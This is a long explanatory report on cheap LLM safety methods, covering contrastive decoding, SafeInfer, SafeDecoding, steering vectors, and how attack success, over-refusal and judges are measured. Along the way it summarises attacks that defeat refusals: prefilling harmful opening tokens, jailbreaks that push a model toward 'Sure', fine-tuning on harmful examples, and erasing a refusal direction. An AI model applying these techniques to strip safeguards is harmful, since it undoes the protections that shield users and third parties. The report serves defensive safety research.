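# Steering and small weight updates as cheap ways to make language models safer

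## What does it mean to "tutor" a language model instead of retraining it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. After this first training, the model will readily follow malicious instructions, so developers train it again to refuse them. The second training changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of stored numbers that determine what it writes, and it requires data, human labour and a lot of computing. Researchers have been looking for ways to get a similar result with fewer resources. Some methods act on the model while it writes and leave its parameters unchanged. Others change a small share of the parameters, or add a relatively small number of new ones, and keep the rest.

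Banerjee and Mukherjee (2026), two computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, call this sort of help "tutoring" in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe*. They expect it to replace the filters that many products use to catch harmful text after a model has written it. Whether it can depends on how the methods work, which in turn depends on how a model gets from a request to an answer.

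### From a request to an answer

Suppose a user asks a language model "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. This list is the token's hidden state, and the rest of the computation updates it.

The updating happens in layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each layer makes two additions to every hidden state. The first comes from the layer's attention heads. A head gives a weight to the current token and to every token before it, then adds in a mixture of information from them according to those weights. By this route the hidden state at "process" comes to carry something about "kill" and "Python" as well. The second addition comes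 from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. If h₄ is a token's hidden state after the fourth layer, the fifth layer computes

h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + f₅

where a₅ is the output of the attention heads and f₅ that of the feed-forward network. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same equation for recent models. The plus signs matter for what follows: since each layer only adds to a running total, an engineer can add something too.

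For example, Gaperon, a model built on Meta's open Llama design, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Attention gives each token access only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire request. The model predicts the next token from that hidden state.

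To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final hidden state by a large matrix, which yields one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These results are the model's probabilities for each possible next token, called its next-token distribution. If the only possible tokens were "Sure" and "Sorry", with scores of 2 and 1, softmax would give "Sure" a probability of 73% and "Sorry" 27%. Many systems then discard the least likely tokens. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, a first word such as "Sorry" can make the whole answer more likely to be a refusal.

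There are four places on this path where a developer can add safety:

- The weights. A change here affects every later answer until someone undoes it.
- The hidden states. An engineer can add a list of 4,096 numbers at some layer while the model runs, and stop adding it whenever that seems wise.
- The next-token distribution. In the toy case, adding 2 to the score of "Sorry" before the draw raises its probability from 27% to 73%.
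- The finished text. A content filter reads the answer and blocks or replaces it, and the model writes exactly as it did before. Many filters check the request too.

Decoding-time steering changes a model's hidden states or its next-token distribution during decoding, the process of turning probabilities into text. A lightweight parameter update makes a lasting change to a small share of the weights, or a small addition to them. One can also reword the input, which *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate category from methods that act during or after decoding. The survey notes that methods that act during decoding often need access to the model's internals. For a closed model such as GPT-4, the company that runs it has this access, but its customers do not.

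### Why not just train it again?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Pre-training gives the model its general ability to write, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety training happens in the next stage, post-training, which needs much less computing power but a lot of human work.

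Retraining usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the training on chosen examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on people's preferences, without a second model. Human feedback is a weak point in both versions. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it as sometimes inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed.

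The cost of retraining is one reason to want an alternative, and *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) notes that this cost grows with the size of the model. Fine-tuning can also overwrite things the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and it is hard to reverse. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) makes reversibility one of its main arguments for steering, since an operator can switch a steering method on and off as needed.

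Speed matters too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. According to the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which removed much of the problem. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists refining the training among the steps to follow. Flattery is a milder fault than help with a crime, but a developer who discovers a safety hole between releases faces the same choice. It can quickly write new instructions, which may only partly work, or remove the fault thoroughly by restoring the previous version, which also loses whatever else the update improved. A method that corrected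 one behaviour without changing the others would avoid both drawbacks.

Some evidence suggests that small interventions could be enough. Pan and colleagues cite the URIAL experiment, in which three worked examples and one system prompt brought a model with no safety training to roughly the performance of a fine-tuned one. If post-training mostly brings out behaviour that a model can already produce, other small interventions might bring it out too. However, this is an optimistic reading of one result, and attackers can also use small interventions to bring out harmful behaviour.

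### Tutoring as Banerjee and Mukherjee define it

Tutoring, in Banerjee and Mukherjee's definition, is "targeted guidance that improves reliability without full retraining". They divide it into three kinds.

Data tutoring supplies training labels cheaply. Their example is a system that learned to recognise nine types of software term, such as the names of applications and libraries, from 170,000 bug reports and manuals with very little hand-labelling. Context tutoring gives the model relevant facts when it answers. Their example is a system that looks up how technical terms are related in Wikidata, a public database, before it replies to a question about Linux. Behaviour tutoring changes how the model responds, through decoding-time steering or changes to its parameters. Their own examples are SafeInfer, which alters hidden states and next-token distributions, and Soteria, which adjusts about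 3% of a model's parameters to make it safer in particular languages.

From here on, this report covers only behaviour tutoring. "Tutoring" is Banerjee and Mukherjee's term, and a search for it will turn up little besides their work. Other researchers speak of steering, inference-time alignment or training-free alignment when the weights stay fixed, and of parameter-efficient fine-tuning when a few of them change. The definition is also rather loose. The work they credit with avoiding the cost of full retraining includes a project that fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on preference data, which most people in the field would call ordinary post-training on a small model.

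The cost comparison depends on whether "retraining" means building the model again from scratch or fine-tuning it further. Developers don't repeat pre-training to fix a safety problem, and they already update released models by further fine-tuning. A tutoring method should therefore be compared with another round of fine-tuning rather than with full retraining, which would make almost any method look cheap.

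Banerjee and Mukherjee argue that most industrial safety systems rely on static filters that block particular words or topics. They call these filters "context-blind" because they miss disguised harmful requests and block innocent ones that contain the wrong word. They want a shift from "rigid, post-hoc content filtering" to models that adjust their own output as a conversation develops. Banerjee makes the same case in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), the doctoral thesis that the shorter paper summarises, and adds that steering should let a model decline harmful requests without becoming less expressive.

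This claim needs testing, and it combines several claims. Steering would have to stop at least as many harmful answers as a good filter does, reject no more harmless requests, and leave the model about as capable as before. The comparison would also have to use a current filter, since a list of forbidden words is easy to outperform. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) does not settle the question, because it compared its method with the unmodified model and other decoding-time methods but not with a content filter. One approach also may not have to replace the other. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* recommends stacking safeguards, so that another may still stop a harmful answer that gets past the first.

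### Three measures

Papers on these methods report three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Utility is how well the model still does ordinary tasks, usually measured by its score on a test of knowledge or reasoning.

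A made-up example shows why all three are needed. A developer sends 200 harmful requests, 250 harmless ones and 1,000 quiz questions to an original model and two modified versions of it.

| | Unsafe answers (ASR) | Harmless requests refused (over-refusal) | Quiz answers right (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 of 200 (20%) | 45 of 250 (18%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) |
| Version A | 6 of 200 (3%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 465 of 1,000 (46.5%) |
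| Version B | 10 of 200 (5%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Both versions do well on ASR, but version B refuses four out of five people who ask a harmless question. Its quiz score doesn't reflect these refusals, and ASR doesn't penalize them, since a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero.

Many papers test models on harmful requests from AdvBench, which has 520 instructions according to *ALTSTEER* (2026) and 500 according to Banerjee and colleagues, who tested on about 200 of them. The instructions are unrealistic because they rely heavily on openly alarming words, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that models often look safe on AdvBench because of this wording. A low ASR on AdvBench is therefore decent evidence that a model refuses blunt requests, but weak evidence that it refuses carefully worded ones.

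*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, 25 in each of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech and violence in video games. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts, in which "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person", and these show whether a model simply answers everything. The team sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model objects and then answers anyway. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Changing the instructions alone can therefore change over-refusal a lot, so a result is hard to interpret without the prompt used. The test is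 also small enough that the gap between 18% and 20% in the table is only five questions.

The usual test of utility is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%. A model that falls from 47% to 46% has lost one of its 22 percentage points above chance. Since models answer only with a letter, the test cannot show whether steering has made their prose clumsy or evasive.

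Measuring ASR is also difficult because someone has to decide which answers are unsafe. Reading thousands of answers is slow and unpleasant, so researchers mostly give the task to another model, called the judge. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 and found that it agreed with human experts on more than 93% of a sample. But when unsafe answers are rare, even a poor judge can have a high agreement rate. If only 3 answers in 100 were unsafe, a judge that labeled every answer safe would agree with people 97% of the time.

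*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked several judges against 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier built for the job caught 97% of the unsafe answers but also flagged a fair number of safe ones. Three general chat models were seldom wrong when they flagged an answer as unsafe, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the unsafe ones. If half of a model's answers were unsafe, then at error rates like these the classifier would give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 58%, and the worst chat model would give one below 4%.

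The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a fixed set of rules did the scoring. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. A drop in attack success rate can still be informative within one study that uses one judge, but comparing one paper's 3% with another's 10% is mostly guesswork.

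## How can the choice of the next word be pushed toward safety?

Adding 2 to the score of "Sorry" makes a refusal more likely, but it does so for every request, including the one about a Python process. A useful method has to determine which scores to change for each request, and by how much. Most methods do this through contrastive decoding, which compares two next-token distributions for the same text, one from a source that tends to give safe answers and one from a source that tends to give unsafe ones. If a token has a similar probability in both, it probably has little to do with safety, and its score should barely change. If the probabilities differ, the method raises or lowers the score according to the size of the gap.

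### Comparing two distributions

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used the idea to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from writing toxic text. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and called it the expert. They trained another copy, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The original model and both copies then read the same text, and a formula combines their scores for each possible next token:

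new score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the original model's score for a token, z⁺ is the expert's, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α is the steering strength. After softmax, this multiplies the token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for it, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. With this setting, if the anti-expert gives a token four times the probability that the expert does, the token's original probability is cut to one-sixteenth before rescaling.

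Their example is the sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Both "his" and "her" could come next, but the anti-expert gives "her" the higher probability, so the formula pushes the sentence away from an assault. A list of forbidden words could not do this because it would not include "her".

The team gave GPT-2 10,000 harmless openings and had it continue each one 25 times. A classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the openings with GPT-2 alone and for 12.8% with DExperts. Using the expert alone lowered the figure only to 46.4%, so most of the improvement came from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Steering away from the anti-expert alone lowered it to 19.1% but made the text noticeably less fluent. The text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts it, was 52, compared with 32 for the full method and 25 for plain GPT-2.

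A pair of helper models built on the smallest GPT-2 did as well as a pair built on the large one. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The steering cut GPT-3's figure from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Toxic language can appear anywhere in a sentence, so it makes sense to correct every token. But whether a model helps with a crime depends heavily on how its answer begins.

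### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests. It began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing each of its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that share to 2.1%. With Gemma, a Google model of similar size, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

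Before safety training, the models had presumably learned from ordinary writing that people who start by refusing rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words, and Qi and colleagues found that it largely does, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the models' next-token distributions before and after safety training at each position in a harmful answer, and found that the distributions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that.

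They blame the way developers train models. In supervised fine-tuning, people write model answers, and nobody writes half a bomb recipe followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never gets to the middle of a harmful answer, so it rarely gets a bad rating for what it would write there.

Anyone who can choose how the answer begins can exploit this. When the researchers began the answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the safety-trained Llama 2 went on to write harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, work less directly, by making the model more likely to open with words such as "Sure, here is".

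Fine-tuning attacks seem to exploit the same weakness. Standard training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%, and its next-token distribution shifted most at the first few positions. Qi and colleagues then repeated the training but penalized changes to the model's predictions strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. The attack success rate reached only 4.6%. This is better evidence than the shift in distribution because it shows that protecting those few tokens was enough to preserve most refusals.

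Developers can also make the alignment deeper. The team trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples, mixing in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. Half the time, they cut a harmful answer off after up to 100 tokens and continued it with a refusal. When an answer started with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization did.

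A model's hidden states still contain information about harm deep into an answer, even when that information has little effect on the words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer and examined the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart at the marker the further the answer had gone. They were much harder to tell apart at the answer's ordinary tokens.

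Shallow alignment makes a model easier to steer, because changing a couple of tokens may be enough. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that a jailbreak can make "Sure" by far the most likely opening while "Sorry" remains among the top candidates. Their method needs only a safer model to steer toward. To create one, they gave the original model 36 harmful requests and used its refusals to train a small add-on that turns it into a more cautious expert model.

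The software then compares the two models for the first two tokens of each answer. It goes down both rankings until they have at least five tokens in common, and gives each shared token a new weight:

new weight = p + 3(p′ − p)

where p is its probability in the original model and p′ its probability in the expert. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.80 in the original and 0.60 in the expert, while "Sorry" has 0.10 and 0.30. "Sure" drops to 0.20 and "Sorry" rises to 0.70. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

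On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, SafeDecoding cut one jailbreak's success rate from 100% to 4% and another's from 100% to 0%. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, which is a crude test. They also report that in 31 of 250 responses the model began by refusing and then agreed to help, a problem one would expect from a method that corrects two tokens and then stops.

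### Subtracting a harm-tuned model

SafeInfer, Banerjee and Mukherjee's example of decoding-time steering, corrects the whole answer, and does so in two phases.

For the first phase, Banerjee and colleagues wrote about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers, followed by one more question. They ran the prompts through the model and recorded the output of a set of attention heads that had proved influential across several tasks. They then averaged each head's output over the prompts and summed the averages to get a steering vector, a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. When a user sends a request, the software multiplies this vector by 0.5 and adds it to the hidden state at layer 9, a little under a third of the way through the model. This is meant to make the model behave as if it had just read a series of refusals.

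SafeInfer's second phase uses a harm-tuned model, which is a full copy of the model fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. When someone asks for something dangerous, this copy is more likely to start with "Sure" than with "Sorry", and SafeInfer steers away from the copy's word choices.

Without an expert, DExperts only subtracts the scores of the harm-tuned copy. This lowers the scores of tokens that the copy makes likely, but it also raises the scores of all tokens that the copy makes unlikely, including those unrelated to safety. That may be part of why DExperts lost fluency without its expert. SafeInfer avoids the problem with the union, an operation that Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) designed for such cases in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*.

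The union takes, for each token, the larger of the two models' probabilities. If T is the token's probability in the target model (the one being steered), H its probability in the harm-tuned model, U the larger of the two and λ the steering strength, the new score is

(log T − λ log U) / (1 − λ)

and softmax turns the new scores into probabilities as usual. The division by 1 − λ comes from Dekoninck and colleagues' general formula, which divides by the sum of the weights, here 1 and −λ. If the target model already gives a token at least as much probability as the harm-tuned model does, then U equals T, everything cancels, and the token keeps its weight of T. If the harm-tuned model gives it more, its weight shrinks to

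T × (T/H)^(λ/(1 − λ))

Suppose that the only possible first tokens are "Sorry", "Sure" and "I", where "I" might lead to "I cannot".

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Harm-tuned model | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After union subtraction, λ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| After union subtraction, λ = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| After plain subtraction, α = 1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

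"Sorry" and "I" keep their weights of 0.40 and 0.15 because the harm-tuned model makes both less likely. For "Sure", T/H is 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. At a strength of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the weight of "Sure" becomes 0.45 × 0.53 = 0.24. The three weights add up to 0.79, and dividing by this total gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30. At a strength of 0.9, the exponent is 9, and the probability of "Sure" falls to nearly zero.

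Plain subtraction with the same exponent as λ = 0.5 instead multiplies the weight of "Sorry" by eight, because "Sorry" is eight times as likely in the target model as in the harm-tuned one. This increase looks useful here, but an irrelevant word with the same ratio would get it too.

SafeInfer uses a strength of 0.99, which makes the exponent 99. A token then loses more than 99% of its weight if the harm-tuned model makes it just 5% likelier, say 0.42 instead of 0.40. This effectively removes nearly every token that the harm-tuned model favours, even slightly, and leaves the target model to choose among the rest. Small accidental differences between the two models could therefore change the wording of harmless answers too.

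Banerjee and colleagues print the formula without the division by 1 − λ, but they probably kept it in their software, because without it a strength of 0.99 would make a one-in-a-million token almost as likely as the top token, and the model would write nonsense.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the union by having models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the union did slightly better than plain subtraction. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.288 to 0.201, compared with 0.208 for subtraction, and its text was somewhat more fluent. When GPT-4 compared the replies in pairs, it chose the union's 40% of the time and plain subtraction's 38% of the time.

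### How much safer the answers become

Banerjee and colleagues tested SafeInfer on six sets of harmful requests. AdvBench, DangerousQA and HEx-PHI (the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used) are broad collections. TechHazardQA covers technical subjects such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, and NicheHazardQA covers topics such as propaganda and conspiracy theories. The team wrote the sixth set, HarmEval, which has about 550 questions based on what OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4.

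| | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | DangerousQA | TechHazardQA | NicheHazardQA | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 20.00 | 49.09 | 12.50 | 43.00 | 31.55 | 21.63 |
| Steering vector alone | 14.62 | 23.64 | 4.00 | 45.57 | 19.92 | 14.55 |
| Union subtraction alone | 1.92 | 5.45 | 5.50 | 8.85 | 2.34 | 1.82 |
| SafeInfer (both) | 2.69 | 3.64 | 3.00 | 6.14 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| SafeDecoding | 4.92 | 6.36 | 5.00 | 9.10 | 2.77 | 6.00 |
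| Self-CD | 3.30 | 4.20 | 5.50 | 20.00 | 8.79 | 9.45 |

Self-CD (self-contrastive decoding) is an earlier method that needs no second model. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as running the same model with and without a safety prompt and using the difference between the two next-word distributions.

Nearly all of SafeInfer's improvement comes from subtracting the harm-tuned model. On AdvBench, subtraction does slightly better alone (1.92%) than with the steering vector (2.69%), but the test used only about 200 questions, so the gap is one or two answers. On the other test sets, the combination does better by at most about three percentage points. On TechHazardQA, Llama 2 did slightly worse with the vector alone than with no defence.

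The vector helps more when the request is disguised. In one experiment, the team rewrote the TechHazardQA questions as programming tasks ("Write a function that performs...") with a list of steps to follow. The unmodified Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 86.85% of the time. The vector alone had no effect (87.71%), subtraction alone reduced the rate to 28.28%, and both phases together reduced it to 16.57%, which is the study's best evidence for using both. The team also tried five standard jailbreaks on AdvBench questions. These jailbreaks succeeded 29% to 52% of the time against the unmodified model, 5% to 13% against SafeDecoding and 0% to 7% against SafeInfer.

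SafeInfer also worked on a model after editing had disturbed its safety. Banerjee and colleagues edited Llama 2 with ROME, a technique that rewrites individual facts in a model's weights. The edited model's ASR on HEx-PHI was 24.45% without SafeInfer and zero with it.

Results were much worse on Mistral-7B, which had much weaker defences to begin with. SafeInfer cut its ASR from 65.00% to 21.54% on AdvBench, and from 72.42% to 48.28% on TechHazardQA. One plausible reason is that Mistral-7B already answers many harmful requests, so its harm-tuned copy doesn't differ from it enough. Where the two models give a harmful token the same probability, the union doesn't change that probability.

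Reported safety levels for the unmodified Llama 2 also differ widely. Banerjee and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to 20.00% of AdvBench and 49.09% of HEx-PHI. Xu and colleagues reported 0% and 2% for the same model and sets, and Qi and colleagues also measured close to zero on HEx-PHI. The studies used different judges and prompts. Banerjee and colleagues told the model to give only the answer and print nothing else, which may have discouraged it from refusing. Part of SafeInfer's improvement on these two sets may therefore come from restoring safety that the test prompt had removed.

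The lowest figure in the table, 1.09% on HarmEval, is the weakest evidence. The team took the questions for both the steering vector and the harm-tuned model from HarmEval, and they do not describe excluding those questions from the test, so the method may look better there than it would on new questions. The study also reports the unmodified model's HarmEval figure as 21.63% in one table and 12.73% in another. The results on the other five sets are better evidence because the method's examples did not come from them.

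### Over-refusal

Banning tokens could easily make a model refuse too much. On XSTest, the set of safe questions that sound unsafe, Banerjee and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 17.83% for the unmodified Llama 2, 20.09% with SafeInfer and 80.30% with SafeDecoding. Mistral's rate stayed at 5.22%. SafeInfer also had little effect on ability. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.90% to 46.47%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 22.29% to 22.07%.

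The 80.30% is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' own tests of SafeDecoding. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to a variety of tasks from 1 to 10, SafeDecoding lowered Llama 2's score only from 6.38 to 6.07. On Just-Eval, which rates answers from 1 to 5, it lowered the average from 4.445 to 4.320. They concluded that the model remained helpful.

Both teams could be right. MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, few of which sound dangerous, while every safe question in XSTest sounds dangerous. The expert in SafeDecoding learns only from refusals, so it is never taught that "kill a Python process" is harmless, and the formula then triples any difference between the expert and the original model. A user who never wrote anything alarming might not notice a change, but someone asking about killing processes or shooting photographs would get a refusal.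 However, the 80.30% comes from a rival team's run of the method, on a model that behaved unusually in that team's other tests, so it would be good to see someone else repeat it.

It is also unclear which responses these percentages include. Banerjee and colleagues write that they "only count responses classified as full compliance as the refusal rate". Taken literally, this would make SafeDecoding the most helpful of the three, but they treat a higher number as worse everywhere else. They may have meant that anything short of full compliance counts as a refusal, or that only full refusals do. These two readings would give different rates, since Llama 2 often refuses only partly. Also, 17.83% is not a whole number of the 250 safe questions (45 of them would be 18.0%), so they presumably averaged several runs or left some questions out.

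Two further details of the evaluation favour SafeInfer. The team chose the strength of its steering vector from a plot of ASR and over-refusal at different settings. If that plot used the same questions as the final test, they tuned the method to the test. They also give no XSTest figure for Self-CD, which leaves SafeDecoding as the only other method in the comparison. The rise in over-refusal from 17.83% to 20.09% is probably real evidence that SafeInfer does not make Llama 2 refuse far too often, but the comparison with other methods is weaker than it looks from the numbers.

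### Contrast without a harm-tuned copy

SafeInfer has to run a second model, as large as the first, for every token. The developer also has to create and store this second model, which readily answers harmful requests, and keep it from leaking. Several newer methods get their contrast from sources other than a harmful model.

The helper models can be small, as in DExperts. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with about 1 billion parameters and a copy of it fine-tuned for safety. Both receive the same text as the large model that is writing the answer. The difference between the small models' distributions shows which tokens safety training makes more or less likely, and SecDecoding shifts the large model's distribution accordingly. The less safe of the two is an ordinary small model, so the method doesn't require training a model on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues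 report attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero against a wide range of jailbreaks on several models, with little loss of helpfulness.

Another option is to run one model under two different prompts. In a simple version, one run puts "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" before the request, and the other puts an instruction to be harmful. The second run's next-word scores are then subtracted from the first's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, improve on this with adversarial contrastive decoding, which uses an optimizer to create the prompts. These are "soft" prompts, made of number lists that replace the ones the model would normally look up for words. The optimizer adjusts the numbers in one prompt until the model refuses harmful requests as reliably as possible, and in the other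 until it complies with them. Both prompts also have to preserve normal answers to harmless requests. The optimization takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, is done once per model, and leaves the weights unchanged.

Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless answers rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4%. Contrasting two hand-written prompts gave 84.4%, so optimizing the prompts added 8 percentage points. Most of the gain came from models with little or no safety training. The chat version of Llama 2 already scored between 98% and 100% on the three sets where the team tested it, which left almost no room for improvement. That starting point is again very different from the one in the SafeInfer study.

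Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the safe prompt and contrasting the harmful one with no prompt. On AdvBench, a version of Llama 2 without safety training then gave harmless answers only 18% of the time, compared with 96% for the full method. Neither side of the comparison was safe, so subtracting one from the other had little safe behavior to amplify. This fits SafeInfer's weak results on Mistral and suggests that steering away from a harmful source works well only if the model on the other side already has some tendency to refuse.

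The method still uses some harmful material, because its optimizer needs examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues got them from a version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples. They needed that model only to prepare the prompts, not to run the system.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) chooses each token by comparing a model after direct preference optimization with the same model just before it. Suppose that training lowered one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raised another's from 0.10 to 0.30. Ordinary decoding would still usually choose the first token, because it was so much more likely before training. Alignment-aware decoding chooses the second, because its probability tripled. To exclude rare tokens whose probability rose by accident, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as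 the most likely one.

Forty human raters preferred the method's answers to those from ordinary decoding of the same preference-trained model 58.7% of the time. Most of the other results also measure how much people, or models that imitate their judgements, like the answers. Some of the preference data concerns harmlessness, but Berdoz and colleagues do not focus on attack success rates, so it is uncertain how well the method would resist deliberate misuse. It still runs two full-size models for every token, and developers can use it only if they have the version of the model from before preference training. Results were mixed for models trained with an older reinforcement-learning method.

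## How can a model's internal activity be steered while it runs?

Contrastive decoding corrects a model's choice of token after all its layers have run. An engineer can also intervene earlier by adding a list of numbers to the hidden states. The hard part is finding a list that makes unsafe answers less likely without changing much else.

### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of text, one safe and one unsafe. An engineer runs both through the model, records the hidden states at some layer, and averages each set. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives the steering vector. Every text also has its own topic, length and style, but over many examples most of these differences cancel out, and the difference in safety should remain. During generation, the software adds a multiple of the vector to the hidden state:

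h′ = h + αd

Here h is the hidden state, d the steering vector and α the steering strength.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the safe examples average (1, 3) and the unsafe ones (3, 1), the steering vector is (−2, 2). Now suppose a request produces the hidden state (3, 1), the same as the unsafe average. With a strength of 0.5, the software adds (−1, 1) and gets (2, 2), halfway between the two averages. A strength of 1 would give (1, 3), the safe average. A strength of 3 would give (−3, 7), which is so far from both sets of examples that later layers might turn it into nonsense.

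Adding a vector also changes the length of the hidden state. The original (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16, while (2, 2) has a length of about 2.83. Some methods, including those that use in-context safety vectors, rescale the result to the original length, which gives (2.24, 2.24). The later layers then receive a state with the usual length but a new direction.

An engineer can replace the subtraction of averages with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The points can be the differences between paired safe and unsafe examples, or all the hidden states together. In the second case the calculation doesn't use the safe and unsafe labels, so it finds a safety direction only if safety is the biggest difference among the examples. SafeInfer's first phase is even simpler because it averages over safe demonstrations without subtracting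 anything.

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced steering in roughly this form in 2023, under the name activation addition. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), they computed vectors from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and used them to control the sentiment and topic of a model's text. Other researchers soon averaged over many pairs to control traits such as flattery. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the hidden states, and that erasing this direction changes whether a model refuses.

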